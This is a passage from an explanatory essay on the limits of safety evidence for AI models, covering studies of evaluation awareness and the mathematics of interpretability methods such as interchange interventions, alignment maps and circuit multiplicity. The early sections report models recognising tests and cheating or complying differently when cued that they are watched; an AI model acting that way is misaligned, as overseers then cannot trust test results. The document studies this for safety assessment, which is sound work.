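The theorem does not imply that any actual model is misaligned, and tests still find real faults and support claims about behaviour under the tested conditions. Santos-Grueiro says it is not a universal impossibility result. The second premise does not cover evidence about a model's internals, and independent knowledge of how the system behaves in untested conditions could rule out the rival in the fourth premise. Such rivals can exist in practice, since Santos-Grueiro built a language model whose compliance depended on signs that it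 was being evaluated.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 language models with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation, and scored the transcript by the share of answers pointing to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

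The AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. An AUROC of 0.76 means the transcripts contain enough information about their origin that Santos-Grueiro's formula allows behaviour to differ by about 30 percentage points.

Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly, not how often they consider the question unprompted. They had to assume that the models answered honestly, and the real conversations they used came from public collections that may not match any company's traffic.

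Other researchers count how often a model mentions a test without being asked. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI examined the written reasoning of six models. Depending on the model, they found mentions of an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use. According to the trade news site Forkast, the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

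Counting these remarks misses some cases. Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness in its model Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for signs of suspicion in the activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the results, reports such signs in about 29% of test transcripts. Anthropic found clear evidence of awareness in the activations or the text in 7.6% of individual conversation turns, but the model mentioned it in only 1.1% of turns.

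These figures show that the third premise of the theorem is realistic for current models. They can't be used to tell which model recognises tests most often, because they come from different tests and count different things.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and behave no differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which saying they were being tested had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. It also cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a high score for detecting tests does not by itself make test results misleading.

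In other cases the effect was large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they suggest that successive models can respond very differently to the same cue.

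Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a larger comparison, in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when an explicit cue indicated that someone might monitor their answers. The average increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

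thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of suppressing that model's internal signals of awareness that it is being tested. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, became modestly more common. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse when it does not suspect a test, in which case the ordinary tests were too favourable. Or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also be suspicious of real attempts, and the ordinary tests would have been accurate.

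Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen compared how often the six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. Infobae adds that the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

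An assessor therefore cannot correct for a model's recognition of a test by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than tested behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. OpenAI published its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and lists evaluation awareness among the limitations.

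### When behaviour is enough

An assessor who only wants to know an average failure rate can make the tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers built tests from real use and predicted how often a new model would misbehave after release. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by more than half, the predictions were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurate than tests with deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases. The new model judged simulated conversations to be tests about as often as it did real ones.

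This removes much of the signal the theorem depends on, though small flaws may remain. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can still reveal a test. The result is also an estimate for the kinds of use in the sample. It does not rule out rare failures or show that people will use the new model as they used the old one.

A record of behaviour can support an exact guarantee if the property concerns behaviour alone and the tests cover every possible input. The system must also always give the same answer to the same input, regardless of anything else, such as the date or earlier inputs. Under these conditions, every implementation that gives the same answers has the same behavioural properties, whatever is inside it. The eight answers of the three-bit system, for instance, fully determine its input-output behaviour. Exhaustive testing can also be practical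 for larger systems. A controller with 20 on-off inputs has 1,048,576 combinations, which a machine running a thousand tests a second could try in under 20 minutes.

No one can test a language model on every possible input. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible inputs of just 100 tokens.

When tests cannot cover every input, independent knowledge can rule out some of the candidate systems. In the epidemic model, early case counts cannot determine β and D separately, but studies of patients can show how long people stay infectious (D). Once D is known, the growth rate determines β, and the two forecasts no longer fit equally well.

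Statisticians can include such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates that they choose before looking at the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this is especially valuable when nobody has observed a failure, because priors intended to be neutral can give conflicting answers. After 3,000 clean tests, one common neutral prior gives an upper 95% limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, and another gives 0.064%. Adding 7,000 clean trials of an earlier model would lower the first limit to about 0.03%. But the EU code's clause on similarly safe models raises the question of whether those trials should count towards the new model.

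A short list of candidates can even give a guarantee for all of them at once. Suppose the assessor knows before testing that the system is one of K candidates, that none of them can recognise tests, and that the tests are a random sample of real use. A candidate with a failure rate above ε passes n tests with probability at most e<sup>−εn</sup>. The probability that any such candidate would pass is therefore at most K e<sup>−εn</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

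ε = ln(20K) / n

With 1,000 candidates and 3,000 tests, ε is about 0.33%. The assessor can then be 95% confident that every candidate that would pass all the tests fails at most 0.33% of the time. This bound applies to every system that fits the description "on the list and passed", so the assessor does not need to know which one it is.

A longer list of candidates requires more tests. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> possible settings. If all of them are candidates, a 1% limit on the failure rate requires about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure. Training makes some settings far more likely than others, so the number of tests needed may be much smaller. To rely on this, an assessor needs evidence about which settings training produces or how the finished network works, and the network's test score alone does not provide that evidence.

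## What an explanation of the mechanism guarantees

An explanation of how a network works could provide evidence that test results don't, because it covers the steps that produce the network's answers as well as the answers themselves. Researchers check such an explanation by intervening on the network and comparing the results with the explanation's predictions. How much a successful check guarantees depends on which other explanations would also have passed it.

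### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm. It treats both as causal models, in which fixed rules compute each variable from earlier ones. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two have matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state this as an equation, which in simplified notation reads

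τ(N<sub>i</sub>) = A<sub>ω(i)</sub>

N<sub>i</sub> stands for the values of all the variables in the network N after the intervention i. The function τ translates these values into values of the variables in the algorithm A, and ω translates i into an intervention on A. The equation must hold for every intervention in a chosen set.

In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on one input, the base.
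2. Run it on a second input, the source, and record the values of the units that supposedly hold some intermediate result.
3. Run the base again, but replace the values of those units with the recorded ones and let the rest of the network continue.
4. Make the same exchange in the algorithm, and check whether the two final answers agree.

The two-gate parity circuit has one intermediate result, m, which is 1 if the first two bits differ. The second gate outputs 1 if m differs from the third bit. With 100 as the base and 111 as the source, the algorithm gives these values:

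| Run | m | Third bit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Source, 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary base and source runs both output 1, but the algorithm predicts 0 after the exchange, so a network cannot produce that 0 by keeping the base run's output or copying the source run's.

A small network can carry out the same two steps on bits a, b and c. The first layer computes p = max(0, a − b) and q = max(0, b − a), so p + q equals m. The second layer compares p + q with c in the same way, and the output is the sum of the two results. On 100, p is 1 and q is 0, and on 111 both are 0. Copying both values from the run on 111 into the run on 100 changes the output to 0, as predicted.

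Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer after the exchange matches the algorithm's. Three bits give eight inputs and 64 pairs. Copying p and q together produces a match on all 64 pairs (100%), while copying p alone produces a match on only 40 (62.5%). With 100 as the base and 010 as the source, for example, the first two bits differ in both inputs, so the output should stay at 1. Copying p alone sets p to 0 and leaves q at 0, so the output changes to 0. Larger networks have too many pairs to test them all, so researchers estimate the accuracy from a sample.

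### Many explanations of one network

A perfect score shows that a network fits an explanation, but other explanations may also have perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for these alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR.

They first listed every possible circuit in this network and ran each one with all other neurons and connections removed. 85 circuits computed XOR without error. For each of these 85, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

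They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be running. Both algorithms achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and 159 ways to match them to the activations remained after the researchers discarded matches that a more inclusive one already covered. The test therefore did not determine which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it. On the question of where, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under matching interventions does not determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

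The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although they counted only the sparser circuits. The median number of matches between algorithms and activations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

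These networks are tiny, and a larger one trained on harder tasks might have fewer competing explanations. So Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so if the whole network has one valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

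Evidence from language models is similar, but it is less clear how much the differences matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports several circuits for the same task in Pythia models, which are openly available language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. These circuits differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the circuits were not interchangeable. The first study varied the inputs used to find the circuits, while the second varied seven defensible choices in the analysis. An assessor who knows only that somebody found a circuit by a reasonable method cannot tell whether other circuits found for the same task would be interchangeable with it.

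Having rival explanations is not a problem if the property that matters holds under all of them. The four functions in the three-bit example did not all give the same output on 111, but each output 1 on at least three inputs. Under every explanation of the XOR network, it computes XOR, but the intermediate steps can differ. One can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", which involves checking whether both bits are 1, or as "a without b, or b without a", which doesn't. If explanations of both kinds fit, the evidence does not establish that the network ever checks whether both bits are 1.

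### When the map does the work

The matches that Méloux and colleagues counted link an algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. In most trained networks, the neurons that carry one variable also carry others. Researchers therefore recode a layer's activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, exchange some of the recoded values, and convert the result back into activations. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, they train the map until the exchanges give the answers that the algorithm predicts.

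A flexible map between a model and an explanation can make almost any explanation fit. Suppose the lookup table for three-bit parity has an extra unit that records m, whether the first two bits differ. Nothing reads this unit, and the table looks up its output from the three bits, so copying m from one run into another never changes the output. The table therefore agrees with the two-gate algorithm only when both runs already have the same m, which is true of 32 of the 64 pairs of runs.

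Suppose we recode the pair (m, r) as (m, n), where n = m XOR r. This loses no information, because r = m XOR n. If we then replace m with the source's value, keep n, and convert back, the conversion recalculates r from the new m. The output now changes exactly as the two-gate algorithm predicts, and the accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. This happens even though the table still never uses m, because the recoding supplies the missing second gate.

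Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar system with four inputs. They note that many people would deny that it really runs the algorithm, even though it passes the formal test.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If there is no restriction on the alignment map, one can align any algorithm for a task with any network that satisfies five assumptions:

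- One could list all the possible inputs in a sequence, as one can with finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, a sufficiently complicated map can work out the original input from the activations and then use it to calculate any variable in the algorithm. After an exchange, the map must produce activations from which the remaining layers give the predicted answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. So the map can carry out the algorithm even if the network works in a completely different way.

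With unrestricted maps, "the network runs algorithm A" and "the network solves the task" both fit every network that satisfies the assumptions. The first description therefore gives an assessor no guarantee that the second doesn't.

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if the mapping between physical systems and a computation is loose enough, far too many systems count as performing that computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the parts of the system must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. The theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it holds even when the mapping has to predict the effects of interventions.

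Sutter and colleagues found that maps of this kind can often be learned. They used the same name-completion task as He, Wu and colleagues, with an algorithm whose single intermediate variable records the order of the names. Only the two largest Pythia models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet a nonlinear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. In another experiment, the task was to decide whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither, and the most complex maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

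These random networks could not do the tasks, so they fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network succeeds. They show that a near-perfect score is possible when there is no learned mechanism to find. However, the search failed for an algorithm that stored the first object and then computed the answer. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map, apparently because even the nonlinear map was not powerful enough.

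### Restricting the map to linear functions

One response is to allow only linear maps, in which each recoded value is a weighted sum of activations. This rules out the XOR recoding. The restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store information along directions in activation space. Geiger and colleagues describe a network, trained to compare pairs of objects, in which no group of neurons matched the proposed variables. Rotating the activation space, which is a linear operation, was enough to reveal the variables.

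The Pythia results also give linear maps some support. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

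A linear search can also miss real mechanisms. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols stored each symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern rather than in its direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model. If one exists, a linear search may find no match for an algorithm that the model runs.

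Linear maps can also produce the opposite error, a false match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change.

Suppose the model stores number as x, which is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the extra neuron holds g, which is −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine. Rotating these two values by 45 degrees gives

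u = (x + g)/√2 and v = (x − g)/√2

For "the man next to the counter", x is −1 and g is −2, so u is −3/√2 and v is 1/√2. For "the woman next to the counter", x is still −1 but g is 2, so u is 1/√2. If we copy this u into the run about the man and rotate back, x becomes (u + v)/√2 = 1. The model then continues with "are", as if the subject's gender controlled the verb.

The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. It links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found parasite features in models trained on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A faithful explanation must therefore succeed under interchange interventions, but an explanation can succeed without being faithful, even if the map is linear.

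### Preferring simpler explanations

Another response is to allow any map but penalise complicated ones. Training seems to reduce the complexity required. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the task, maps with one or two layers eventually achieved perfect alignment. An assessor could compare the simplest map that works on the trained network with the simplest that works on a random network, and treat a large difference as evidence that training produced something like the algorithm.

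This comparison does not establish how much complexity is too much. The false explanation of the lookup table needs only a single XOR, so a mild penalty on complexity would not exclude it. The same problem arose with probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the information instead of finding it. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or limit a probe's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved.

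Simplicity can also be measured in more than one way. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. For instance, an explanation with three variables and a complicated map has fewer entities than one with ten variables and a trivial map, but it may take more bits to state.

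Sometimes two explanations tie for simplest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a system with one input bit, X, and two internal units, A and B, that both copy X. The output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output when B is set to 0, and the same holds with A and B swapped. These two are the smallest circuits that work. No preference that treats A and B alike can choose between them, and both are wrong because the system uses both units.

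More interventions settle this case. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 makes the real system output 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. Setting A to 1 instead also makes the real system output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the explanation with both units predicts all the results.

The same approach distinguishes the lookup table from the two-gate circuit. Changing the unit that records m, without any recoding, would change the circuit's output but has no effect on the table's. An assessor can therefore test an explanation by checking whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions that nobody used to find it. In a large network, it is hard to decide which interventions are fair tests. If variables are spread over many neurons, changing one neuron may have little effect even when the explanation is right.

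### Testing on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since it needs perfect information about the network and the inputs. This suggests testing a map on data not used to train it. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on different ones, its accuracy was low. A new sample containing the old names would not have revealed this failure, because in the other experiments the maps did generalise to unseen data of the same kind.

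Requiring a map to generalise rules out maps that memorise, but not every false explanation. The recoded lookup table passes on all 64 pairs, so no new inputs remain on which it could fail. The rotation that links gender to number would also work on new sentences, as long as the model kept storing gender and number the same way. An ordinary run would expose the rotation explanation, since the model writes "is" after a singular subject of either gender, but it would not expose the false explanation of the lookup table, because the table's ordinary answers are all correct.

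Geiger and colleagues also treat generalisation as central, but for a different reason. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map aligns the two, and regard the theorem as a recipe for controlling the network. But they think such an alignment may still be a poor explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do in new circumstances. An explanation helps them predict this only if it uses variables that the network uses to process new inputs.

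Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate variables in language models. Knowing whether a model had these variables in place helped predict whether it would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, including versions on which other prediction methods failed. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and an altered version might change the currency. Finding the variables in place is better evidence of how a model will handle such changes than a high score on the original task, but it supports prediction only for changes like those the researchers tried.

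### Accepting explanations that predict and control

Some researchers think a unique explanation is unnecessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view of neural networks, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control behaviour. In 2024, critics objected that interventions found by distributed alignment search might activate normally dormant pathways in a model. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control.

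This is reasonable when control is the goal. Someone who wants to change "is" to "are" can use the rotation that mixes gender with number, even though the model normally ignores gender at that point. They apply the rotation each time, so it is part of the system whose behaviour they are predicting.

A safety guarantee usually concerns the network running without the map. Suppose a model has a unit that records whether a request is dangerous, but the rest of the network doesn't use it, and the model refuses requests based on a list of forbidden words. With a suitable map, exchanging the unit's value could switch refusals on and off. This wouldn't show that the model refuses whenever the unit detects danger, because a dangerous request that avoids the forbidden words would activate the unit and still get an answer.

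The two kinds of mechanics are interchangeable because a proof shows that they always make the same predictions. Rival explanations of a network that agree on the interventions tried so far may still disagree on the next input.

### What removing a part shows

A simpler way to investigate a mechanism is to remove part of the network (ablation) and see what changes. If the behaviour disappears, the network needed that part under the conditions of the test. The part may have been contributing even if the behaviour remains.

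In the system with two copies of X, removing either copy leaves every answer unchanged, so someone who removed one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But removing both makes the output 0 for every input. The result also depends on what replaces the removed part. The circuit containing only A gives the right answer for every input if B is set to 0, but fails on X = 0 if B is set to 1. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, which found that ablation scores in real models are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant design choices.

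Self-repair, the compensation that Thomas McGrath and colleagues observed in Chinchilla 7B, is a further complication. When a layer was removed, the remaining parts behaved differently, whereas in the two copies of X, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. The final output after an ablation therefore reflects both the loss of a part and the other parts' response to that loss, which can make an important layer look minor.

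To find backups, researchers have to remove parts in combination, and n parts have 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, which is more than a million for twenty parts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) makes this manageable by testing every subset of a small group of neurons that researchers would otherwise report as the circuit. In pretrained language models from three families, alternative subsets that could produce the same answer were common when the model's confidence in that answer was low and less common when it was high. A claim that a behaviour depends on certain neurons may therefore be true for some questions and false for others in the same model.

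This matters if a developer removes the components that seem to produce a dangerous capability. Testing the network afterwards shows only what it can no longer do on the tested inputs. The capability may also depend on other components, and an untested input may activate a backup.

### Untested inputs of the same network

Even a correct explanation with a perfect score may fail on an untested input. For example, we can add a unit d = max(0, a + b + c − 2) to the parity network with units p and q, and have the output subtract d. On every input except 111, d is 0 and the network works as before. If researchers test interchange interventions with only those seven inputs, all 49 pairs succeed, and the explanation is right that p and q carry m. But on 111, d is 1, so the network outputs 0 instead of 1.

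The researchers have described the active mechanism correctly but left out a unit that was inactive in every test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. The omitted unit is a small example. Random sampling from all eight inputs would probably reveal it, and a statistical certificate of the kind He, Wu and colleagues define could bound the chance of a false claim. But a sample of a language model's inputs may easily miss one that activates such a unit.

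An explanation guarantees the network's answer to an untested input if two further conditions hold. The network must represent the input in the way the explanation assumes, and the parts that the explanation leaves out must not change the result. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a child who sees two pairs of shapes or faces and can tell whether both pairs match or both pairs differ. If the child uses a general algorithm, it should also work for pairs of arrows, provided the child correctly recognises which arrows match.

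These conditions make the explanation useful even before anyone has established them. A test record alone doesn't indicate where an unexpected failure might come from. With the explanation, an assessor knows to look for inputs that the network represents wrongly and for omitted parts that interfere. In the parity network, the assessor can check both from the weights. The values of p and q are correct for every combination of bits, and d is 0 whenever at most two of the bits are 1. The assessor can therefore conclude, without running the network, that the explanation gives the right answer for seven inputs and the wrong one for 111.

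Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard along these lines, in which researchers have to justify leaving any component out of their explanation. This standard is hard to meet even for an old language model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so if an explanation names three of them, researchers still have to rule out an effect from the other 141, and from all the layers between them, when the model gets a new input.

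## When two networks run the same algorithm

Explaining one network takes so much work that researchers would like to reuse the explanation on others. This depends on the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations converge too. If only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to another.

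Much of the argument about universality concerns small networks trained on a single task, modular addition.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. The networks usually arranged the numbers around circles, but the researchers concluded that networks with different designs then used different algorithms to combine them.

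With 12 numbers, each step around the circle is 30 degrees. The clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles. For 10 and 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is 30 degrees after a full turn, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 30. A midpoint in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees, would give the same answer, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza.

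Both algorithms give every candidate answer c a score and choose the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 + 3, the clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.87, while the pizza algorithm gives 0.26 and 0.22. The pizza algorithm fails altogether on numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

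Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a network with constant attention, which always gave both inputs the same weight. When they kept only one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The score of the correct answer in this network varied only 17% as much among pairs with the same difference a − b as it did over all pairs. In a network with ordinary, learned attention, the figure was 85%, which fits the clock algorithm better. Other networks used more complicated methods or ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once.

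### A more abstract algorithm

These algorithms may be versions of a more abstract one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' computation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one work out a number from its remainders.

For example, 12 is 3 × 4, so the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to find 10 + 3 modulo 12. Dividing 10 and 3 by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing them by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Dividing 5 by 4 leaves 1, so the answer must also be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1 because it is the only number on both lists.

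This does not work for 59, which is prime, but waves can do a similar job. With the smaller prime 11, for example, 10 + 3 gives 2. A wave that completes one cycle over the eleven numbers and peaks at 2 is positive at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A wave that completes three cycles and peaks at 2 is positive at 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists. If a network adds the heights of the two waves, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores about 0.70. The answer is much clearer than with the first wave alone, where the scores would be 1 and 0.84.

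McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They proved that the number of different waves needed for a clear gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks they examined followed this pattern. In networks without attention, they could replace the input to every neuron with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. In networks with attention, the later layers also needed a more complicated type of wave. This broad description still excludes some methods, such as looking up each sum in a table.

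Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks are also alike at a more detailed level. In a clock and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons. Plotted in those dimensions, these inputs formed the same disc for both networks, as they would if each network had added the positions of the two numbers. The researchers conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. This conclusion covers trained networks but not every system that adds modulo 59, because someone could still build a clock network by hand.

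A third design joined the codes for the two numbers end to end, and its first layer kept their positions separate, in four dimensions. These four dimensions preserve the order of the inputs, which the disc loses because 10 + 3 and 3 + 10 land on the same point. All three designs fit the description in terms of approximate remainders, so the description does not determine whether the first layer keeps the order.

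The clock and pizza networks share the disc, but the pizza networks' scores depend much more on a − b than the clock networks' scores do. Whether the two run the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of description.

### Equivalent interpretations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make the level of description part of their definition of equivalence. They call an algorithmic explanation of a network an interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements either one also implements the other.

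Consider three procedures for finding the parity of three bits:

- Check whether the first two bits differ, then check whether the result differs from the third bit.
- Check whether the first two bits differ, then reverse the result if the third bit is 1.
- Check whether the last two bits differ, then check whether the result differs from the first bit.

The first two procedures have the same implementations because they use the same intermediate result in the same way. The third procedure always gives the same answer as the first two but uses a different intermediate result, so a circuit that only compares the first two bits and then uses the third bit does not implement the third procedure.

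Equivalence in this sense helps with the entailment step. Two interpretations with the same implementation class settle exactly the same properties, so a proof that starts from one also holds for the other. The conformity step is still necessary.

The definition works only if the level of detail is fixed. Sun and Toneva prove that any two networks that compute the same function have equivalent interpretations if the level can be chosen freely. The two networks have identical descriptions when each is treated as a single box that turns inputs into outputs. It is also possible to build a third network that runs both originals side by side and averages their answers, and both original algorithms are then valid interpretations of it.

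Exact equivalence is a demanding standard, so Sun and Toneva also define a distance between interpretations. For every implementation of one interpretation, find the nearest implementation of the other, and do the same in reverse. The largest of these distances is the distance D between the interpretations. They then relate D to R, which measures how badly a linear map converts the activations of one network into those of the other. In simplified notation,

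(R − e)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ K<sub>1</sub> + K<sub>2</sub> + R + e′

K<sub>1</sub> and K<sub>2</sub> are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. L measures how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the activations, and e and e′ combine approximation errors.

The left-hand side shows that very different activations imply different interpretations, if L and the errors are small. The right-hand side gives less support for inferring that interpretations are equivalent because their activations are similar. Suppose the activations match perfectly and there are no errors, but implementations of each interpretation can be 5 units apart. The two interpretations may still differ by as much as 10 units. Similar activations are weaker evidence of equivalence when the interpretations are broader.

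### Measuring congruity

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. Their measure, congruity, does not require anyone to know what the interpretations are. For two networks, the procedure is:

1. Find components of each network that do not affect its performance on the task.
2. Alter some of these components to make variants, which should have the same interpretation as the original.
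3. Run the networks and their variants on the same inputs and record the activations.
4. Score 1 if the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, and 0 otherwise. Do the same for the second network, and add the two scores.
5. Repeat with new variants and calculate the average total s, which lies between 0 and 2. Congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two sets of implementations are the same, each network is closer to its own variant about half the time, so the average total and congruity are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the total is 2 and congruity is 0. For example, if the first network is closer to its own variant in 11 of 20 comparisons and the second in 10 of 20, the total is 1.05 and congruity is 0.95.

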